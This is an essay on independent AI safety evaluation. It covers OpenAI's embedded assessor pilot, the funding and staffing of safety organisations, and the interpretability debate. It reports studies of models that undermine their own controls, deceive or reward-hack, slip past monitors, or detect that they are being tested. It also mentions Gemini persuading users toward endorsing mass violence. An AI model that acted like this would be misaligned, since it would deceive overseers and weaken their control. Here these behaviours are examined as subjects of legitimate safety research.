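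In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 22 September, OpenAI then published the areas and principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give companies such time so that attackers cannot exploit a weakness as soon as they read about it. The delay is harder to defend when a finding concerns the company's conduct, because the public may need to know about it promptly.

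OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI gave them different tasks and terms:

| Evaluator | Main question | Scale and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and results, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
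| Goodfire | What do a model's internal computations reveal about problems during training? | A continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own platform | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | One training run at first, with a later test of monitoring agreed in outline | Saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
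| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | One report on released models only, after OpenAI requests redactions |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task as intended.

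In explaining the programme, OpenAI said that public reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, and that deep access would help assessors uncover failures it had not anticipated. It also said that the work supported its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. ITPro gave more weight to political pressure. California had sued OpenAI that week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

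The financial terms vary too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR's general policy is to take no funding from AI companies. Apollo and Goodfire are for-profit companies that need paying customers, so a good relationship with OpenAI could be valuable to them whatever they earn from this pilot.

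Goodfire has the weakest claim to be an outside check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. He also cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale would still give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

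### What the assessors may see and publish

How much access "embedded" auditors have depends on the terms of their agreement. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

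Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since Apollo argues for embedded evaluators partly on the grounds that such models can do harm before release. The committee will receive the complete findings, so the public has to trust it to act on anything alarming about those models.

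Apollo's access has similar limits. It covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or reveals intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest which employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the choice.

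Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off during a training run, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record that shows the same thing. Checking is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI should not be the only possible source of confirmation when it is the company under examination and controls the records.

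Both organisations are allowed to tell readers when these restrictions affect their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, readers know to be careful about the conclusion, but they cannot tell whether the missing evidence would have changed it. The right is most useful if readers compare these disclosures across several assessments, because a developer that keeps withholding the same kind of evidence would stand out.

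### Objections to the pilot

Critics mainly objected that OpenAI had promised more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said she thought that only two of the four assessors would be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The article also reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage an employee who wants to raise a concern privately.

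OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking.

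Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine has a conflict of interest, because its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. But the terms the article criticises come from the announcements. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, when METR wanted access to code and infrastructure close to an employee's.

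Some control by OpenAI is hard to avoid, because no company could let outsiders copy its most valuable code, and screening visitors for security is sensible. The access needed also depends on the question, since someone reviewing tests does not need everything that someone studying a training run needs. The stronger objection is that OpenAI decides nearly all of these matters itself. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes over access, or check whether a redaction really protected a secret. The Safety and Security Committee is a step towards this, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

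Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the pilot, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and with credible partners, but should also say clearly that it does not meet Altman's promise. That is a fair reading of the terms. Outsiders used to test mainly finished models, and now some will examine training data, monitoring records and unreleased versions. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, after its six weeks, with broader and deeper access, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

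The four assessors are not really competing in this phase, since each has its own question. This reduces the risk that the most lenient one wins the work, but it also means that no second assessor checks any of the answers. OpenAI will choose whom to invite next, so an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company now.

### The dismissed employees

Evaluators inside a company also depend on staff willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, before announcing the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

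OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account, CNBC reported, and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising their contracts.

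The two accounts may describe the same events, because an employee who gave an evaluator more than the company had approved could have both broken a rule on sensitive information and helped the investigation. Public statements do not show what the three employees shared, whether the evaluators needed it, or whether OpenAI treats similar breaches the same way when no evaluator is involved, so the dismissals do not prove that OpenAI punished people for cooperating.

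They could still discourage cooperation, because other employees have to guess what they may tell an embedded evaluator without permission. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing those limits and promising not to punish anyone who stays within them. When OpenAI announced the pilot, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

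### Pooled funds and assignment by lot

The remedies differ in which part of the problem they address. The next table sets them side by side.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it may leave open | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | An evaluator's income no longer comes from the company it tests | Who selects the evaluator and grants access | Anthropic supports it as a long-term aim |
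| Random assignment | A company cannot choose a lenient evaluator | Whether enough qualified evaluators exist | Tested on pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A government decides who is qualified | Whether companies can shop among licensed bodies | California's governor signed SB 813 in September; the federal FRONTIER Act has been before Congress since July |
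| Registry of auditors | The public can see who the auditors are | Payment, selection and access | California's governor signed AB 1405 in September |
| Compulsory audits | A company cannot avoid being audited | How strict the audits are | Illinois's SB 315 is law, and its audits start in 2028 |

A pooled fund would collect money from every developer and pay evaluators itself. The amounts would probably be small for these companies. The illustrative workload of 26 person-years, for testing 12 new models once each, would cost $7.8 million a year if each person cost $300,000 a year. That is $1.3 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Computing could cost much more. If each of the 5,760 person-days needed as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation did, about $22,000, it would add around $128 million, or $21 million for each company.

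American accounting already has a fund of this kind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and gets most of its budget from a fee on listed companies. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its fee. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them, and the board only oversees those firms. A similar body for AI could repeat some of the evaluators' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

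Even if evaluators were paid from a pooled fund, a developer could still refuse access to one it disliked. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this if the developer had to accept the result. The assigning body could list the evaluators qualified to test a particular risk, remove any with a serious conflict of interest, and draw one by lot.

Random assignment only works if the list has more than one qualified evaluator. If SecureBio is the only available organisation that can test a model's biological capability thoroughly, a draw among biology testers changes nothing. With three qualified organisations, a developer could not predict which one it would get, and none of them would have to win its approval. A larger field is therefore more useful when developers do not control the selection, but it could make matters worse if the organisations had to compete for the contract.

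### Licences, registries and compulsory audits

In June 2025, Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, introduced its framework for licensing them. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks government oversight is necessary because evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". An evaluator caught playing down a flaw could lose its licence, so licensing raises R, the loss from being caught, in the earlier calculation.

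But someone has to catch it, and a regulator that never repeats a test or examines an IVO's reasoning would barely change d, the chance of discovery. Fathom calls its framework a marketplace, which suggests that companies would choose among the licensed IVOs. If so, the regulator would need to watch for companies that switch IVOs after a bad result, and for IVOs that pass nearly everyone. It could also keep the power to assign a second IVO when something looks wrong.

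California has gone furthest with this idea. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes what the state calls the first framework of its kind in the country, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs.

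In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with a key provision on IVOs. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said he told one of the sponsors that the company supports the IVO provision. He would prefer federal requirements for independent assessment, but thinks California can help set the rules until those exist.

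Support from developers makes these laws easier to pass. It may also mean they expect the rules to suit them, since a licensed body's approval could reassure customers and legislators without requiring much of developers. Whether the rules do suit them will depend on how regulators use their powers. A company that supports IVOs in general may object to one that has the right to see its training data or publish an unfavourable report.

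A registry is the lightest of these measures. It can help a customer find out who did an audit, and it would be more useful if it also recorded each auditor's funding, clients and past findings. Researchers could then check whether an auditor's conclusions became more favourable as its income from one company grew. Registration alone is little evidence that an auditor is competent or independent.

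Compulsory audits would cover developers that currently avoid outside scrutiny. They would also give every developer a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, because it could no longer go without one. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and most violations still went unreported. Before the first Illinois audits in 2028, regulators will have to decide whether a developer may choose its auditor, how easily it may replace one, and who will repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

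## Whether new organisations take people and money from existing ones

Compulsory audits and random assignment both need a supply of qualified evaluators. A new organisation adds to that supply only if it brings in people or money that the field would not otherwise have had. If it hires ten researchers from METR and Apollo with a grant that METR would have received, the field does no more testing than before.

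### Many applicants and few supervisors

Hobbhahn cited the number of good applicants whom safety organisations turned away as evidence of unused talent. The best recent evidence on why they reject such applicants comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme. In the last quarter of 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI developers, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and grant-makers. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, and some were about policy.

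The main shortage they described was of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each one can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organisation may be unable to grow even when it has the money. It therefore looks for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start, and finds them mainly through past work together or recommendations from people it trusts. Some larger organisations instead had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

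Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and it has filled 18 of the 20 junior places. If 300 people apply and 60 of them are good enough, it will turn away 58 good candidates. Doubling its budget would not let it hire any of them until it found another senior researcher. A start-up would need about 15 supervisors to employ all 58. If it recruited those supervisors from established organisations, those organisations would lose as many junior places as the start-up created.

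In 2023, Hobbhahn thought that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that experienced people at the large developers did little mentoring because their employers were hiring too slowly. If he was right, a new organisation could develop new supervisors as well as use existing ones. But this would take time, and its first recruits would get less help than they would at an established one.

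AI tools may be making juniors less useful. According to MATS Research, senior engineers get more out of AI coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, which weakens the case for creating organisations mainly to employ the current surplus. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, and such people are plausible founders.

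The interviews give impressions rather than measurements. One person conducted and analysed all of them, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of its account. But the finding that employers cannot absorb more junior researchers is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a programme that trains them.

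Other evidence available by April 2026 supports the same conclusion, though much of it also comes from MATS and its staff. Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, by one unpublished count they will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times the technical workforce in the September 2025 dataset. Research managers are particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers to manage well.

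Senior operations staff are scarce too. A good head of operations, who looks after hiring, contracts and finance, can enable an organisation to employ several more researchers. Every organisation needs someone to do this work, so dividing the same researchers among more organisations makes the shortage worse. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that he had stopped worrying about operations after setting up Apollo, because plenty of good people wanted such jobs. Later evidence suggests that plenty of people still apply, but few have both senior experience and knowledge of the field.

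Evidence about founders is much weaker. Someone who collected the published material in April 2026 guessed that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. There might be enough potential founders but too little support for them, which would call for incubators and starter grants rather than more recruitment.

Money alone does not solve the hiring problem. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She worried that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems independently was growing too slowly.

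METR has grown, however. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express described it earlier in 2026 as a 30-person non-profit, and CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October. Over the same year Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30, so it added about 22 people while METR added fewer than 20. This counts against Ben West's argument that larger organisations add more people. But it is only one pair of organisations, and Vals AI probably hires many people who would not suit METR.

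### Moves between employers

The effect of a new organisation also depends on where its staff come from, and the evidence on this consists mostly of individual careers. Barnes left OpenAI to start what became METR, so a developer lost someone to outside evaluation. Two of Apollo's founders went to Goodfire, so one safety organisation gained at the expense of another. Ajeya Cotra's move from Open Philanthropy to METR gave an evaluator an experienced researcher, but people who can assess new organisations are also scarce.

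Developers can usually pay more than anyone else. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, puts the median salaries of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He names three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He thinks access may have attracted such people even more than money, because outsiders cannot see how the companies make decisions. He compares the trend to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate.

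None of the people he names was an evaluator, and professors' salaries are a poor guide to what METR or Apollo pays. Still, the comparison suggests that a new evaluator would find it hard to compete with developers for researchers. A developer can offer a high salary and everyday access to unreleased models, while an outside evaluator has to negotiate access for each test.

When a new organisation hires someone from a developer, the field gains a safety researcher if that person was making models more capable, but the developer's own safety work suffers if they were already working on safety. MATS Research found that developers have two quite separate kinds of safety job, research and building safety measures into products. Outside organisations compete for the researchers, but developers fill the product jobs largely with engineers they already employ. New evaluators are therefore unlikely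 to draw many people away from product safety.

### Donors' money and investors' money

METR plans to spend about $71 million in new commitments on work including tracking how far AI speeds up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because donors can pay a commitment over several years, but the increase is still large. As of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still seeking funding for all three of its main lines of work.

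If each employee costs $300,000 a year, $71 million would pay for 50 people for almost five years, excluding computing costs. METR's difficulty in hiring is therefore easy to believe. At least for now, another donation to METR might do less good than the same amount given to a group that has people ready to start but cannot pay them.

Vals AI raised money from a different source, investors who will want a return, and announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. LMArena (2026), which compares models using feedback from the public, had announced a $150 million round that January. It sells evaluations to developers and other businesses, and by December 2025 customers were using its services at a rate worth more than $30 million a year.

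The investors in Vals AI and LMArena would not have given this money to a charity, so the two companies took little or nothing from safety non-profits. The investment also did little for the kinds of testing that the field lacks, because neither company's service is mainly a test for dangerous capabilities or deception. LMArena helps developers learn which answers people prefer, and Vals AI measures how well models do professional work.

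Goodfire uses investors' money to do interpretability research that safety researchers want. OpenAI's reported interest in buying it for over $5 billion suggests that people see a lot of commercial value in that research. A charity studying the same questions could not have sold shares to those investors. It could have become a company, as Apollo did, but then it would have needed a product or a paying customer.

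An ordinary safety non-profit raises money on a different scale. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, held its first fundraiser in six years. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million. Small donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme, matched $1.6 million of it. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz later gave MIRI $10 million, nearly three times the fundraiser's total.

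Smaller grants can also support useful evaluations. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a grant of $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also describes a grant of $200,000 to Apart Research for six months of similar evaluations. In 2026, METR raised about a hundred times as much as these two grants combined.

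| Money | Amount | Source | Open to an ordinary safety non-profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Mainly philanthropy | Partly, if the donors would have supported other groups |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $3.4 million | Small donors and matching funds | Yes |
| MIRI, later gift | $10 million | One donor | Yes, if he supports its work |
| Founders Pledge, FAR.AI and Apart Research | $0.7 million | Philanthropy | Yes |
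| Vals AI, August 2026 | $40 million | Investors | No |
| LMArena, January 2026 | $150 million | Investors | No |

Government contracts are another possible source of money. A small part of METR's income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A new non-profit could bid for such work, but governments will usually want evidence that the bidder can do it.

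### Dependence on a few funders

Separate non-profits often rely on the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched donations to MIRI and recommended grants to METR. MATS Research says it could not run its upcoming programmes without three funders, two of which are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Two non-profits that apply to it in the same year may be competing for one budget.

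New organisations also compete with existing ones for grant-makers' attention. In spring 2026, only about 30 to 60 people worldwide were making grants in AI safety, and together they gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some said they were missing good opportunities because they had no time to look at them. So Cotra's 2023 point that assessing a start-up takes time from other grants still holds.

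These constraints were tighter in 2023. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied to Hobbhahn's call for more organisations that year by saying that the fund was short of money and strategic direction. The fund supports independent researchers and small projects. The manager said that even if it doubled its fundraising, it would probably support more independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organisations. The manager also guessed that other funders tended to save their money, follow Open Philanthropy's lead or choose obviously safe projects.

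Funders have grown since that reply. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, went from four grant-makers to ten. But the manager's reasoning still applies whenever money is short. A fund that prefers to renew its existing grants protects established organisations and leaves less for applicants who have no record yet.

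More money may come from people who work at AI companies, especially if Anthropic goes public and its employees become much richer. METR, the best-known evaluator, would not compete with new evaluators for these donors, because it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Other non-profits could take the money, though an evaluator that did so would face some of the same doubts about its independence as one that developers pay.

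### When a new organisation is a net gain

Suppose a new organisation has ten staff, and each gets 70% as much done as they would at an established one. Some loss of output is likely at first because a new organisation lacks tested methods and developers' trust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Few new evaluators could get such access.

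Suppose that a share d of the ten would otherwise have worked at an established body, and that the rest would have done no useful safety work. The new organisation produces 10 × 0.7 = 7 units of work, where one unit is what a person does in a year at an established body. The established bodies lose 10d units, so the net gain is 10(0.7 − d). The field gains 4 units if d is 0.3, gains nothing if d is 0.7, and loses 2 units if d is 0.9.

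The value of d is hard to know in advance. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay in 2023 had led a data science team, had spent about a year and a half on independent safety research, and wanted to start an organisation after rejections from many existing ones. The reader later added that the essay had led to a good position, although a funder might reasonably have assumed that this person would stay without a job in the field unless they started an organisation. Other rejected applicants could also find positions later, so d tends to be higher over longer periods.

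The formula assumes that existing organisations never replace the people they lose. If they hire replacements from outside the field who are r times as productive as the people who left, they lose only 10d(1 − r), and the net gain becomes 10(0.7 − d(1 − r)).

| Share who would have worked at an established body (d) | No replacements | Replacements half as productive (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4 | +5.5 |
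| 0.7 | 0 | +3.5 |
| 0.9 | −2 | +2.5 |

Even if all ten staff came from established organisations, the new organisation is a net gain as long as their replacements are more than 0.3 times as productive as they were. This is easy to achieve for junior posts, because many good applicants are waiting, but much harder for senior posts, which may stay empty for a long time.

Senior people can also change the result through the juniors they supervise. Suppose only two of the ten would otherwise have worked at an established body, but both are experienced leads. With d at 0.2, the first formula gives a gain of 5. But if each lead would have let the established body hire three more juniors, that body loses eight people's work rather than two, and the field ends up one unit worse off. If a headcount limit would have prevented those hires anyway, the gain is 5 again. Whether the field gains or loses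 in this example therefore depends on whether the established body could have grown.

Later growth strengthens the case for the start-up. If d is 0.8, the field loses one unit a year at first. If the staff become as productive as those at an established body from the third year, the field then gains two units a year and is four ahead after five years. If the organisation closes after two years, the field has lost two units. With an even chance of either outcome, the expected gain is one unit, which is a small return for five years' work. It falls to zero if the chance of survival is one in three.

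A start-up funded by investors does not reduce donors' budgets, but one funded by a safety donor uses money that could have achieved something elsewhere. Little is lost if the grant would otherwise have added to the reserves of an organisation that cannot find staff. But if it would have paid a team that was ready to test models and had no funding, the loss could be most of a year's work. Before making a grant, a funder can ask the founders and their first hires what other offers they have, and ask their current employers whether they could fill the vacated posts.

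## Whether interpretability has too many organisations

A funder considering an interpretability group also has to ask whether its research will be useful. Some critics doubt that interpretability will ever make AI much safer. If they are right, the field has too many interpretability organisations, even if each one works on a different problem. Critics of evaluators complain mostly about repeated work and dependence on developers, and few of them deny that good tests are informative.

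### Amodei's call for more researchers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for expansion in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). His main worry is that a deceptive model may behave well in tests. Researchers who could read its internal computations might catch the deception directly. They might also find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, and block jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) systematically instead of discovering them one by one.

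Amodei hoped interpretability would provide the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, and he expected this within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

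Much of the optimism at the time came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the activations from those features. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept a person can recognise, whereas a single neuron usually responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

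With this method, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so these were probably no more than a few per cent of the total. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see its effect. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. By 2025 the company was tracing how features combine. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which helps to trigger one for Austin.

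Amodei wanted other developers to spend more on interpretability, and many more academics and independent researchers to work on it, because much of it resembles basic science and does not need huge computing resources. He recommended it to neuroscientists in particular. This is a fairly good argument for new university groups, since recruiting neuroscientists who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety takes no one away from METR or Apollo. His timetable is a weaker reason to found organisations, because a group that started when he wrote had less than three years to train people and produce something useful before the end of 2027. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups and planned to use the research to win customers in industries that value explanations.

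### Hendrycks and Hiscott's call for fewer resources

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued for the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Their essay for AI Frontiers is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by finding the neurons and circuits behind each behaviour. They compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere. The numbers that make up a frontier model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They expect any explanation that short to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

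Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor record. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, barely changed when parts of the model had random values. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did a single task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". They want funders to scale down and to plan on the assumption that the approach will fail.

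The argument from complexity is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to detecting one kind of problem, which may require only a rough understanding of the model. The field's record is more worrying, although a list of failures cannot show how often the research succeeds.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models' internals through representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons at once. They say it has helped make models more honest and harder to attack. It is still interpretability in the broader sense, so following their advice could change what interpretability researchers do without much reducing how many there are.

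### The results for sparse autoencoders

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most recent example was Google DeepMind's decision, in March 2025, to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the company's interpretability team had tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, to see whether they did at least as well as a simple alternative called a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score one property. Researchers use labelled examples to set the weights.

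The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one from the new examples, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

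The autoencoders helped the team find a mistake in the data. One feature seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made similar comparisons on a wide variety of datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but combining them with simpler methods did not consistently beat the simpler methods alone. Kantamneni and colleagues also found mistakes in datasets without using autoencoders. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But Apollo Research reached a similar result for detecting deceptive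 behaviour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) then used artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They did not think everyone should stop working on them, since it is hard to tell which of the method's flaws can be fixed. They also pointed out that harmful intent may be too vague a concept for any small set of features to capture. Their view is still unusually strong evidence of misdirected effort, because they had put a lot of their own time into the method. It supports moving researchers to other methods, but does not show that there were too many researchers.

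### Nanda's middle view

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that it would probably be harder for a model to fake its internal computations than its behaviour. But the tools for reading those computations also make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. One commenter thought that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of the tiny part of a model it tried to explain.

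Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. If, for example, ordinary tests miss 30% of hidden problems and an internal check misses 60%, only 18% get past both, provided the two miss problems independently. The internal check is then worth having even though it misses most problems. It adds nothing if it finds only problems that the ordinary tests already catch. Even with full independence, it would take 12 such checks, on top of the ordinary tests, to catch 99.9% of problems, which is roughly what Nanda means by high reliability.

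He would probably put reading a model's chain of thought ahead of interpretability as the next priority. A commenter who agreed with him had been dismayed for years by the field's emphasis on interpretability. The commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive, and did not see how it would help anyone use such a model safely. Another commenter thought that academic tests might make interpretability look less necessary than it is. Developers train their public models hard to appear friendly, so their output may reveal less than that of a model researchers built for an experiment.

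Nanda has since described the most ambitious hopes for the field as probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. But *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he did not want people to "massively scale down" investment. He has become enthusiastic about probes, which he called "really boring" but effective. Wiblin put the number of researchers in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds.

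In late 2025 his team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models in full and now chose practical problems on which it could measure progress. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a probe, and to design something more complex only if those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested. Simple steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods.

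*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach rewards whatever beats a quick alternative, whether or not it improves understanding of the model. Research that needs several years to become useful could lose its funding. The objection is reasonable, but funders also need some sign that long-term research is making progress, and the team's approach allows a limited period of open-ended exploration.

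The change also affects how many specialist organisations the field needs. If a probe is often sufficient, evaluators with access to a model's internals could learn to use one themselves. Fewer would then need help from a separate interpretability organisation, except on problems that simple methods cannot solve.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

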